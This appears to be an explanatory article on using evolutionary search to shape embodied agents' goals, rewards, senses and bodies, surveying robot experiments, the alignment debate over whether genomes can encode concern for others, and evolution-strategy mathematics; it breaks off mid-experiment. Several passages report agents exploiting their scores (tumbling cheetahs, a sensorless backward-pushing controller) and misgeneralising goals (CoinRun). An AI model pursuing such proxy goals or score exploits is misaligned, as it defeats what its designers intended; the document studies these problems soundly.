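# Evolutionary methods for shaping the goals and perceptual biases of embodied artificial agents

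## What it means to evolve an agent's goals and perception

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated creature that senses and acts through a body. Evolutionary search is a way to design such an agent without working out the design by hand. A program makes random variants of a population of agents, scores each variant and builds the next generation from the best. Most of this work has evolved controllers, which turn sensor readings into movement, but the same procedure can set what an agent finds rewarding, how it learns, what its sensors pick up and what shape its body has. It sets all of this before the agent has any experience.

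Natural selection shaped the hungers and fears animals are born with, and their readiness to notice some things over others. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, hope a similar process could give a machine drives and senses that lead it to learn the right things.

Alan Turing was the first to propose evolving machines, in the 1950s, according to Floreano and Keller (2010) in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*. He thought that machines able to adapt and learn would be too hard for a person to design, but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them. Evolutionary algorithms followed in the 1960s and 1970s. Experiments on robots began only in the early 1990s, when Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada in Lausanne evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot called the Khepera,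 and a group at the University of Sussex did the same for a gantry robot. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and neural networks of simulated creatures, and in 2000 Hod Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved moving machines in simulation and printed the best of them in plastic. The field became known as evolutionary robotics. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) traces its roots to artificial life, cognitive science, behaviour-based control and genetic algorithms.

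### One evolutionary run

One of the simplest runs that Floreano and Keller describe used the Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot. It has eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Each sensor feeds an input neuron, and the input neurons connect to two output neurons, one per wheel. The genotype is the inherited code from which the experimenters build an agent. In this run, it is a string of bits that sets the strength of those connections.

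The run starts with 80 random genotypes. Each one controls a robot for a short lifetime in a looping maze, and at first the robots drive randomly. A fitness function scores each lifetime, giving higher scores to robots that get around the maze efficiently. The highest-scoring genotypes become parents. The program pairs them, swaps stretches of code between them and mutates a few bits at random to produce the next generation, which then goes into the maze.

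*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* sorts the ways of picking parents by how much information about fitness they need. Roulette-wheel selection uses the actual scores, rank-based selection uses only their order, and tournament selection only compares a few candidates with each other. The evolution strategy, another type of evolutionary algorithm, keeps one set of network weights, makes many copies with random noise added, and shifts the weights toward the copies that scored well.

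In the maze experiment, most robots drove without collisions in fewer than 100 generations. Selection also fitted their behaviour to the limits of their bodies in two ways that nobody had asked for. The fitness function did not include direction, yet in all three populations the best robots drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that led with the other side hit more corners and left fewer descendants. The robots also settled at about half their top speed. Their sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and they crashed when the experimenters forced them to go faster.

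### Adding learning

Each maze robot's network stayed the same throughout its life, so the robots never learned, and all the improvement happened between generations. If agents can also learn, there are two loops. The outer loop, evolution, runs across generations and changes genotypes. The inner loop, learning, runs within one agent's lifetime and changes its behaviour. The inner loop can use any learning method, but modern AI usually uses gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights step by step in the direction that most improves a score.

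In *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) ran both loops on simulated robots made of blocks and hinges. The robots' task was to visit a series of target points. Each genotype specified a body plan and the controller's starting weights. Every new robot had 280 learning trials to improve those weights before the program measured its fitness. The experiment ran for 30 generations, each keeping 25 survivors and adding 25 offspring. Each generation therefore used 7,000 learning trials to produce 25 new fitness scores for the outer loop.

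The experiment compared two rules of inheritance. Offspring got the weights their parents were born with under the Darwinian rule, and the weights their parents had learned under the Lamarckian rule. Lamarckian populations ended about 25% fitter, and matched the Darwinian populations' final fitness by about generation 14. Real animals do not pass on what they learn in this way, but robots can, so their designer has to choose between the two rules.

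The outer loop can also set the reward an agent learns from, as well as its starting weights. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes how this works in nature. Evolution slowly changes an animal's internal reward, which determines what the animal learns, while learning quickly changes its behaviour to get more of that reward. Genes can also alter the animal's senses, learning system and instincts.

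### Fitness, reward and learned goal

For a robot that should bring water to people who need it, "goal" could mean at least three different things.

The fitness function is the score that determines which variants the search keeps. For example, the engineers might count how many thirsty people got a drink at the end of each simulated day. The robot never sees this number, but it affects whether the robot has descendants and what they are like.

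The robot's reward function is an internal signal that it learns to increase. The robot cannot measure thirst, so the signal has to depend on something its sensors can detect. It might rise when the cup in the gripper gets heavier, and again when somebody takes the cup. Evolution can set the reward function if the genotype encodes how much each event raises the signal.

The learned goal is what the trained robot pursues. Ideally, this is getting water to thirsty people. But if the thirsty people in every training building sat at the kitchen table, a robot that had learned to carry full cups to kitchen tables would earn the same reward and the same fitness. People would notice the difference only when someone was thirsty elsewhere, such as in the garden.

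Fitness and reward are easy to confuse, partly because some experiments use a single score for both, as Luo and colleagues did. Biologists' vocabulary adds to the confusion. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) calls survival and replication an organism's "terminal goal" across generations, and calls things like temperature regulation its "instrumental goals" within a lifetime. In the terms used here, survival and replication belong to fitness, and an animal does not need to have them in mind.

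An agent can also have a fitness function and no reward. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, simulated a small body in a dish with food, steered by a controller of just twenty numbers. Each controller runs for a limited time on an internal clock, which runs twenty times more slowly near food. When its time runs out, a mutated copy of a controller that is still alive takes over the body. No controller receives a reward or a score, but the share of time spent near food still rose from about 3% to between 68% and 86%. Shkolnikov accepts that survival acts as a fitness criterion on the population. In an easier version of the world, selection produced an exploit, meaning behaviour that succeeds in a way the designer did not intend. The controller pushed the body constantly backward without using any sensor, which kept it just inside the food zone.

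The learned goal can also differ from the reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as learning a goal that earns high reward in the training environments but not outside them. The standard example, retold in *Institutional AI* (2026), comes from the video game CoinRun. The reward was correct, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

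These agents were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning rather than evolved, but the reason they failed also applies to evolution. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent pursuing a stand-in for the true goal is close to optimal when situations that separate the two are rare enough in training. If the thirsty person is away from the kitchen table on one training day in a thousand, a table-seeking robot loses about a thousandth of its fitness, which is too little for selection in a population of 80 to have much effect.

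### Perceptual bias and world model

An inductive bias is anything built into an agent before learning that makes it learn some things more readily than others. A perceptual bias is an inductive bias in the senses, a built-in tendency to register some features of the world and to ignore or distort others. For example, the water robot's vision might respond strongly to hands, faces and cups and hardly at all to the colour of the walls, so it would learn about people sooner than about the walls.

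A world model is an agent's internal representation of how its surroundings work and respond to its actions. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes world models in current robotics as learning how the environment changes when the robot acts, so that the robot can test plans by predicting their results. The water robot's world model would include the facts that a tilted cup spills and that a sleeping person will not take a cup.

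Perception also limits what the robot can pursue. If its senses cannot distinguish water from clear bleach, it cannot have the goal "bring people water". The closest goal it can have is "bring people clear liquid".

Evolution can produce something like an internal map even when the fitness function doesn't directly reward one. In a second Khepera experiment from Floreano and Keller, the robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps in a 150-step trial, and a black patch in one corner recharged it. The fitness function measured only wheel speed and distance from the walls. After 200 generations, the best robots roamed the arena and returned to recharge when about 10% of the charge was left. The experimenters found activity in the robots' networks that combined location with battery level, which they compared to the "place cells" that track position in a rat's brain. This activity is good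 evidence of a map, but it is less clear whether the robots could predict the effects of their own actions, as they could with a full world model.

Sensors shape the result just as much in recent work with no reward signal. At Harvard's Kempner Institute, Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues put tens of thousands of simulated agents in large grid worlds where food and water could lie far apart. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) reports that agents with better sensors, such as a compass, reliably evolved long trips between the two. In small worlds, useful behaviour often appeared and then vanished.

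### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak claim, that evolution can build useful inductive biases into an agent, is now hard to dispute. The runs above are examples. In social behaviour, *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* combined reinforcement learning with a structured form of natural selection and obtained agents biased toward cooperation. But a bias counts as useful here if it helps with whatever the fitness function measures.

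The strong claim is that evolution can give agents goals and concepts that match human aims. Thomas Kwa made the case for it in *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?* (2022). Human evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence with human values, so if nobody can work out how to write those values into a machine, it might be possible to imitate the process. Kwa gave this less than a 20% chance of being a good idea. It depends on human values surviving moderate changes to the history that produced them, and on somebody identifying which features of that history mattered.

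*Against Coercion* (2026) offers a newer version of this idea, arguing that "natural alignment" is possible if the evolution of AI is relevantly similar to ours. Future agents would then inherit a moral sense from earlier models, or adopt one because it is rational, as long as they live among agents that keep benefiting from cooperation. The argument depends heavily on that last condition, and it is not obvious that a very capable machine would keep benefiting from cooperation with people.

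To test the strong claim one has to say what would count as a match, and there are four places to look.

1. Behaviour. The robot brings water to people who need it, in buildings it has never seen as well as in familiar ones.
2. Reward. The events that raise its internal signal are ones people would also call good. A thirsty person drinking qualifies, and a cup leaving the gripper does not.
3. Learned goal. When the thirsty person is no longer at the table, or wherever else thirsty people used to be in training, the robot goes to the person.
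4. Concepts. The robot's internal categories divide the world roughly as people do, so that "water", "thirsty" and "no, thank you" each correspond to something it can represent.

A match in one respect does not guarantee a match in another. The CoinRun agents had the right reward, and their behaviour looked right throughout training, but they learned the wrong goal. A match in concepts may make the other matches easier to achieve. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) argue in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* that an agent that represents the world as people do will learn human values more easily. Still, a robot could understand thirst perfectly and have no interest in relieving it. The strong claim requires a match in both learned goals and concepts, but most evolutionary experiments have measured only behaviour.

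### "Self-evolving" agents are mostly something else

Many robotics papers from 2026 use the word "evolution" for a different process. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its own parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, to perform better in future. This definition doesn't require a population. Population-based methods are one of three families in the survey, alongside learning from reward and learning from demonstrations.

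In *EmbodiedEvo* (2026), a typical case, a coding agent practises in one scene by writing robot control code, running it and observing the results. As it practises, it builds and revises a store of reusable skills and written lessons. The store is then frozen, and a fresh agent uses it in new scenes. The model's weights, the task goals and the robot interface stay fixed throughout, so the process cannot change what the agent tries to achieve.

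*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists such systems by what each one changes, which is mostly skills, code libraries or the harness, the software that surrounds a model and runs its output. PhysicalRSI comes closest to selection because it proposes, evaluates, selects and inherits changes, but what it passes on is still harness, skills and memory. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cites two systems that search over variants of something more basic: the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over agent programs and scores them on a benchmark, and Eureka, which generates reward code for robots. Eureka is relevant to evolved goals because a different reward can teach a different goal.

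The most ambitious proposal is *Self-evolving Embodied AI*, in which Feng, Wang and Zhu (2026) want agents to revise their memory, tasks, predictions of the world, representation of their own body, model design and even their body. An agent that revised its tasks would be changing what it is trying to achieve, and they list goal drift and unsafe task generation among the obstacles. They say no existing system makes all of these revisions. Such a system would still be a single agent rewriting its own aims during its lifetime, with no outer loop to select among the results.

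## Choosing which parts of the agent evolve

The designer of an evolutionary search has to decide which parts of the agent the genotype specifies and which are left to learning or set by hand. The main candidates for evolution are the weights of the finished controller, the weights that learning starts from, the learning rule, the reward function, and the sensors and body. These options differ in how much control they give the designer over what the agent ends up pursuing.

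### Policy weights

A policy is the rule an agent's controller follows, and in a neural network the weights encode that rule. In the Khepera maze robots, only the policy weights evolved.

This helps the designer control the agent's goals, because an agent that never learns can't learn to depart from the behaviour the designer tested. But selection still can't separate a table-seeking water robot from a thirst-seeking one if they act alike in every test building. Neither robot can adapt to a house with an unfamiliar layout.

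Specifying every weight also gets harder as networks grow. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) compares the worm *C. elegans* with humans. A complete table of the connections between the worm's 302 neurons needs at most about 90,000 bits, far less than the 200 million or so its genome can hold. The human genome holds roughly a billion bits, but a list of the connections in the human cortex would need at least 10<sup>15</sup>, around a million times more.

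### Starting weights

The genotype can instead set the weights at birth and let learning change them, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment with block robots. Many animals also rely heavily on innate abilities. Zador's *Critique of Pure Learning* gives the example of mice whose burrow-building depends on their genes rather than on the parents that raise them.

The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain, so it must contain rules for wiring it. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and he and his colleagues built an artificial version. A large network performs the task, and a much smaller network acts as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small network outputs the strength of the connection between them. The program repeatedly trains the large network for a while, fits the small one to the resulting weights, and rebuilds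 the large one from the small one.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the genome had 1,973. The rebuilt network classified 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. With a genome about a thousand times smaller than the network, accuracy was 79%. On colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

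The result most relevant to goals came from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal rewarded for running forward. Networks that started from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which earned about as much reward as running. Networks that started from a compressed genome ran normally. When Shuvaev and colleagues raised gravity by 50%, these networks also adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which first had to unlearn their odd gaits. The researchers' explanation is that a small genome can't encode overfitted behaviors.

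That is encouraging, but a small genome favours simple strategies, which aren't always the intended ones. An agent meant to carry the cup to whoever is thirsty might evolve the simpler goal of carrying it to the table. Inherited weights can also slow learning on a different task. A network that started with digit-recognising weights learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights. The team used gradient descent for both loops, for efficiency, so their results show that a small genotype can hold a lot of skill, but not that mutation and selection would find it.

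### How learned behaviour becomes innate

In 1896, J. M. Baldwin proposed how learned behaviour could become innate even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned, a process now called the Baldwin effect. An animal born with part of a useful behaviour can learn the rest, so it survives and passes on the part it was born with. Selection then favours descendants that have less to learn, until the behaviour is largely innate.

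Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a deliberately extreme case. Each organism has a network with 20 possible connections. There are 2<sup>20</sup> ways to connect it, about a million, and only one of them improves fitness. Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three variants:

- 1 makes the connection.
- 0 leaves it out.
- ? installs a switch, which the organism sets by learning.

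The organism learns by trying a random combination of switch settings on each trial, and it stops if it finds the right network.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes is no fitter than one with none, so selection has no effect until some organism gets all 20 right by luck. With learning, a nearly correct organism has an advantage. An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the network on each trial, and one with 15 correct genes and 5 switches has a 1 in 32 chance. Organisms with more correct genes therefore tend to find the network sooner and leave more offspring. An organism with a gene fixed at the wrong value can never find it.

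The learning population found the good network after producing far fewer than 2<sup>20</sup> organisms, while the population without learning never found it. If it had, the good genotype would probably have died out, because mating breaks up the set of 20 genes and would have left it with fewer than one good offspring on average.

The last few genes were under little pressure to become fixed, because an organism with two switches left has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the network on each trial and fails on all 20 trials only about 0.3% of the time. Too much learning can slow evolution for a similar reason. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks for pattern recognition and found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slower with either none or a great deal.

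This suggests that a designer who hopes learned helpfulness will become innate may only partly succeed. Once every robot quickly learns to help, there is little selection pressure to make the rest of the behavior innate, so the rest still depends on how each robot develops.

The model also assumes that an organism can recognise the right network when it finds it. Hinton and Nowlan note that the organism must have this ability before the Baldwin effect can start. So the effect can turn a learned way of reaching a goal into an instinct, but only if the agent already has something like a reward function.

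### Learning rule

The genotype can also encode a learning rule, which sets how much experience changes the weights, in which parts of the network, and when. The agent then starts out knowing little, and what it learns depends on its surroundings. This gives the designer only indirect control over the agent's goals, but the details of the learning rule can still matter.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), by the physicist and AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the brain simply linked its alarm to the current thought, the person would learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the sight of the spider first forces attention onto what the eyes are seeing, and that the circuit that learns what to fear updates only while attention is there. The same alarm signal would then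 teach the person to fear spiders instead.

### Reward function

When the reward function evolves, the agent still has to learn how to earn the reward. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward. Byrnes's *Two subsystems* suggests that the cortexes of squirrels and humans likewise run broadly similar learning algorithms, but that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards things like social status.

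Changing the reward function is the most direct way to influence an agent's goals, and the function may also be small enough to make the search easier. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the innate human reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants.

But those learned wants are the ones people would care about in a robot. Wanting to get out of debt, for example, comes from innate drives combined with years of learning about money. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series Byrnes has kept revising, describes a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they like. With the wrong one, the agent ends up indifferent to human welfare, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows what the right one would be.

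### Sensors and body

Evolved sensors limit what the agent's reward can depend on. The water robot, for example, can't tell water from bleach, so its reward can't depend on the difference. An evolved body determines which actions are possible and which are easy to learn.

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, evolved only the body. Each run began with 576 simulated bodies, all with a spherical head and cylindrical limbs. Each body's controller started with random weights and was trained by reinforcement learning for 5 million steps. A body's fitness was its average reward near the end of training. The program then repeatedly picked four bodies at random, made a mutated copy of the fittest, trained a controller for the copy from scratch and removed the oldest body. A run trained about 4,000 bodies over roughly ten generations.

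Within those ten generations, the time the best bodies needed to reach a set level of performance fell by half. In one lineage, the eighth-generation body matched the first-generation body's final score in a fifth of the time. The fitness function measured only performance at the end of learning, so it did not reward learning quickly. Gupta and colleagues found that later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control from the start. They call the faster learning a Baldwin effect, although walking never became innate.

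Harder environments produced more capable bodies. Some populations evolved on flat ground, some on hills and rubble, and some had to push a box across the rubble. The box-pushers evolved pincer-like arms and outperformed the flat-ground bodies on seven of eight new tasks.

Learning can also speed up the evolution of a robot's body. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021), robots that learned after birth took 8 generations to reach a speed that took 21 generations without learning. Later generations gained more from learning than earlier ones, so in this experiment evolution made the robots more dependent on learning.

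Evolving only an agent's body gives little control over its goals, because the same body can serve opposite goals. For example, a gripper that is good at handing someone a cup is also good at taking it away.

### Why a genotype can't point at another person's welfare

Suppose a designer wants the water robot to care whether people are well, and tries to write that into the genotype. The obvious plan is to reward the robot whenever it believes that somebody is better off. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues that human genes could not do the equivalent. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, uses the fear of death as the main example, but the argument applies just as well to concern for others:

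1. People learn their concepts during their lives. Turner thinks our world model is mostly in the cortex, and that the cortex starts out more or less random. A newborn has no concept of another person's welfare.
2. Nobody can know in advance which neurons will end up representing a concept, or how. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.
3. The genome has to specify its circuits without knowing what the brain will learn. It can connect a reward only to neurons whose role is predictable.
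4. So the genome can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about someone else's welfare and stays quiet otherwise.

The argument doesn't apply to the senses. The nerve cells leading from the eye are in predictable places, so the genome could connect a simple detector for cute faces to a reward. Turner concludes that genes specify fairly simple circuits and a way of learning, and that most human values develop indirectly from these.

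One objection is that learning might put concepts in roughly the same place in everyone, so the genome could specify the location of "person" relative to, say, the areas that detect edges. Turner answers that the brains of people blind from birth develop a very different layout. A circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would miss the concept in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone. A commenter replies that a different physical layout may not mean a different algorithm. Turner put the chance that the genome can access several such mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

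Whether the argument applies to an artificial agent depends on which parts of the agent evolve. It doesn't apply to the Khepera robot that returned to its charger, because evolution set that robot's weights directly, including those behind its map-like activity. Evolved starting weights could also make the location of some concepts more predictable. But a concept like welfare probably needs a large network and a lot of experience, and if so, the first two premises are hard to avoid.

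Another commenter suggests using examples to identify a concept. To reward thoughts about trees, the genotype could store a few pictures of trees and, once the agent has learned, connect the reward to whichever neuron responds to them most strongly. The concept wouldn't need a fixed location in the network, and a designer could try the method with recordings of people in distress and people being comforted. The commenter thinks it may work on current networks but doubts it would still work on an AI much more capable than people, because the AI's concepts might be very different from ours.

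If Turner is right, a designer should not expect to find "care about humans" anywhere in an evolved genotype. The search would have to find simple rewards and learning rules that lead to concern for humans when the agent grows up in a suitable environment. The agent's values would then depend on the environment as well as the genotype, so changing the environment could change them. Turner is fairly optimistic about this approach because human genes seem to produce concern for others in this way.

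People differ in how much they care about others, which is one reason for optimism about selecting for concern. Turner notes that the most caring of 1,024 randomly chosen people is far more caring than the average, so a modest amount of selection has a large effect. This helps only if some members of the population already care about others, and a thousand random controllers may include none that do.

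### Kulveit's reply: evolution reused older circuits

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner's essay that evolution never had to search the cortex for concepts. Organisms were finding food and avoiding danger long before they had anything like a cortex, and some do so without any neurons. By the time large learning networks appeared, the genome already encoded circuits for regulating hunger, fear and mating. Evolution then connected these networks to the old circuits through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state.

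When someone sees a lion, the learned network recognises it, older circuits release stress chemicals, and the person feels the change in their body. The learned network constantly predicts such feelings, so its concept of a lion becomes tied to fear. The genome needs to specify only the bodily state to avoid. A later review of Turner's essay makes the same point with a thought experiment in which just imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers a bodily fear response.

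Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed these older circuits, but asked for evidence that they give the genome access to abstract concepts. Kulveit was unsure whether to call this mechanism direct or indirect, so the two disagree less than it seems.

The reply works best for goals that concern one's own body, such as eating or staying safe. It works less well for concern about others, because another person's thirst is not a state of the robot's body. A designer following Kulveit would first evolve a simple robot that regulates a few internal variables, such as charge, temperature and damage, and add the large learning network afterwards. To get concern for people, at least one internal variable would have to respond to how people are doing. It might rise at the sound of crying, and the robot would learn to keep it low. But the robot could do this either by comforting the person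 or by leaving the room.

### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes accepts the obstacle and tries to explain how evolution overcame it. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and starts out producing useless output. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* praises this account as a remarkable synthesis of the research.

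Each subsystem has its own sensory processing. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead because a circuit in its brainstem detects the shape and triggers the escape. The genome could not have specified this response through the visual cortex, because the cortical neurons that come to represent such shapes, if any do, are not fixed in advance.

A small learned predictor links the two subsystems. It takes input from all over the learned network, but the genes specify where its output goes, so the innate circuits can use that output no matter where the learned network stores the concept. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates this with goslings, which follow whatever they imprint on 13 to 16 hours after hatching. In Byrnes's sketch, a crude innate detector signals "mother" when something roughly suitable is in view, and the predictor learns to give the same signal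 for whatever the gosling is seeing. When the window closes, the predictor stops learning, and its output then rewards the gosling for staying close to that particular object. Because the detector is crude, goslings also imprint on boots and boxes.

Turner answers that imprinting starts from something the animal can see, so examples like this don't show that genes can reach an abstract concept. Byrnes needs a further step to get from seeing a person to caring how that person feels. When we watch someone get punched in the stomach, our idea of his stomach being punched overlaps with our idea of our own being punched, so our brain briefly produces a weak version of the reaction we would have to being punched. Byrnes proposes that innate circuits detect when we are thinking about another person and briefly turn attention away from our own bodily feelings. Any feeling the predictors output at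 that moment is then probably the other person's, and the steering subsystem can reward or punish us for it.

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and, at best, oversimplified. If he is right, the genotype for a caring robot needs a detector for people, predictors with fixed outputs, and a circuit that turns another's apparent feelings into reward. Evolution could shape all three, because none requires knowing where a learned concept will be stored. The robot may also need internal states that resemble ours, since one that has only ever lacked electricity might have no reaction that overlaps with thirst.

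Selecting for competence would probably not produce such a circuit. Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require the usual social instincts, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of them but understand the world well. The proposed circuit produces both compassion for people we like and spite toward people we hate, so a designer would have to control whom the robot comes to like.

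## Choosing between evolution, gradient training and hand design

After deciding which parts of the agent to leave open, a designer must choose whether to evolve each one, train it with gradients or write it by hand. Many projects mix the three methods. Gupta and colleagues, for example, wrote the reward by hand, evolved the body and trained the controller.

### How the three methods work

Gradient training gets the most information out of each trial. Backpropagation works backwards through the network from the score and calculates how the score would change if each weight changed slightly. One pass does this for every weight, even in a network with a million of them. But backpropagation needs a chain of smooth formulas from the weights to the score, and such a chain rarely exists when the score depends on the outside world. For example, no formula connects a weight in the water robot's network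 to the number of people who got a drink. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by varying the robot's actions at random, then using backpropagation to make the actions that led to high reward more likely.

Evolution needs only a final score, such as a count made at the end of a trial. The drawback is that each trial gives only one number, however many weights the agent has.

Evolution needs no gradient, so it can train systems that backpropagation can't easily handle. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies it to networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it where the score depends on comparing a model's answer with its separate statement about that answer.

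Hand design relies on a person's understanding of the task. It can work without any trials, and other people can read and check the result. It suits a speed limit or a short reward function, but a person can't choose a million weights by hand.

### The evolution-strategy update

The evolution strategy is the evolutionary method closest to gradient training, so its formula is a good place to compare the two. Let μ be the agent's current weights, f the fitness function and σ the noise scale. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noisy copy of the agent then has weights μ + σε. The strategy tries to raise the average fitness of such copies:

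J(μ) = E[ f(μ + σε) ]

Here E means the average over all possible noise. The gradient of J follows in four steps:

1. Write x for the weights of a copy, so x = μ + σε. J adds up the fitness of every possible x, weighted by the probability of drawing it. That probability is proportional to exp(−|x − μ|² / 2σ²).
2. Moving μ changes the probability of drawing x, but not the fitness of x. So only the probability needs differentiating, and f can have jumps and flat stretches.
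3. The derivative of the probability with respect to μ is the probability itself times (x − μ)/σ².
4. Since x − μ = σε, that factor equals ε/σ.

This gives

∇J(μ) = (1/σ) · E[ f(μ + σε) · ε ]

The gradient of average fitness is the average product of fitness and noise, divided by the noise scale. A program can't average over all possible noise, so it draws N noisy copies of μ, averages over those and moves μ a small step in the resulting direction.

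Suppose an agent has one weight, equal to 2, and the noise scale is 0.1. A copy with noise +1 has a weight of 2.1 and scores 5. A copy with noise −1 has a weight of 1.9 and scores 3. Fitness times noise is 5 for the first copy and −3 for the second. The average is 1, and dividing it by the noise scale gives an estimated slope of 10. Measuring the slope directly gives the same answer, because fitness rises by 2 when the weight increases by 0.2.

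Adding a constant to every score does not change the estimate's true average, because the noise averages to zero. Programs usually subtract the population's mean score first to make the estimate less erratic.

### How small mutations turn evolution into gradient descent

An evolution strategy combines many copies at each step, but even a single line of mutants can follow the gradient. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses one of the simplest evolutionary methods. A program adds random noise to every weight of one network and measures the loss, a score that training is meant to lower. It keeps the mutant if the loss has fallen and usually goes back to the original if the loss has risen, with a bigger rise making it less likely to keep the mutant.

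Over the distance of one small mutation, the loss is almost linear, so about half of all mutations raise it and half lower it. The program rejects more of the mutations that raise the loss, so the weights follow a random walk that drifts downhill. Their average change per step is −(βσ²/2)∇U, where U is the loss, σ is the size of the mutations and β measures how strongly the program rejects mutations that raise the loss. This average change is a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the program never accepts a rise in the loss, the drift still points down the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

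Whitelam and colleagues checked this by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a deep network with 7,489 weights, each weight's average over 100 evolutionary runs was almost the same as its value under gradient descent, though individual runs varied widely around that average. By the paper's formulas, the random part of each step in that network is about 150 times as long as the useful part, so evolution is a very inefficient way to reach the same result.

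Evolution and gradient training differ in degree. If the mutations are small and the score is the same, evolution will probably find much the same agents as gradient descent, including ones that exploit the score in the same ways. This no longer holds when mutations are large, when members of the population interact, or when mutations change the network's structure as well as its weights.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, proved a similar result for evolution strategies. If the noise scale shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, the update converges to the ordinary gradient for a broad class of fitness functions. This scaling result doesn't show whether the noise in a particular network is small enough for the update to approximate the gradient.

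### Larger noise favours robust solutions

With larger noise, average fitness can be highest at a different place from fitness itself. Suppose again that an agent has one weight, and that the noise scale is 1. Fitness is 10 on a peak of width 0.1, 6 on a distant plateau of width 4, and zero everywhere else.

At the centre of the peak, a copy stays on the peak only if its noise is between −0.05 and 0.05. That happens about 4% of the time, so the average fitness is about 0.4. At the centre of the plateau, a copy stays on the plateau if its noise is between −2 and 2, which happens about 95% of the time, so the average is about 5.7. The evolution strategy therefore favours the plateau, even though the best score there is lower. The preference depends on the noise scale:

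| Noise scale | Average fitness at the peak's centre | Average fitness at the plateau's centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

The noise also helps the search find the plateau. The ordinary gradient is zero wherever fitness is flat, so gradient ascent starting there would never move. But if the weight is one unit outside the plateau's edge, some noisy copies land on the plateau, so average fitness rises towards it at about 1.5 per unit.

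Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed the same effect in simulations in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. On a test landscape shaped like a hill with a small zero-fitness hole at the top, a search with large noise settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the noisy copies of the central agent landed on the high ground around it. The central agent itself had the worst possible score. Anyone who wants a single finished agent should therefore test the central agent by itself.

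Lehman and colleagues then compared three ways of training a simulated humanoid to walk: an evolution strategy with a noise scale of 0.02; a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects individual networks; and TRPO, a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. Each method trained networks with about 167,000 weights to a score of about 6,000. The researchers took ten networks from each method, made 1,000 noisy copies of each network and compared the median copy's score with the original's.

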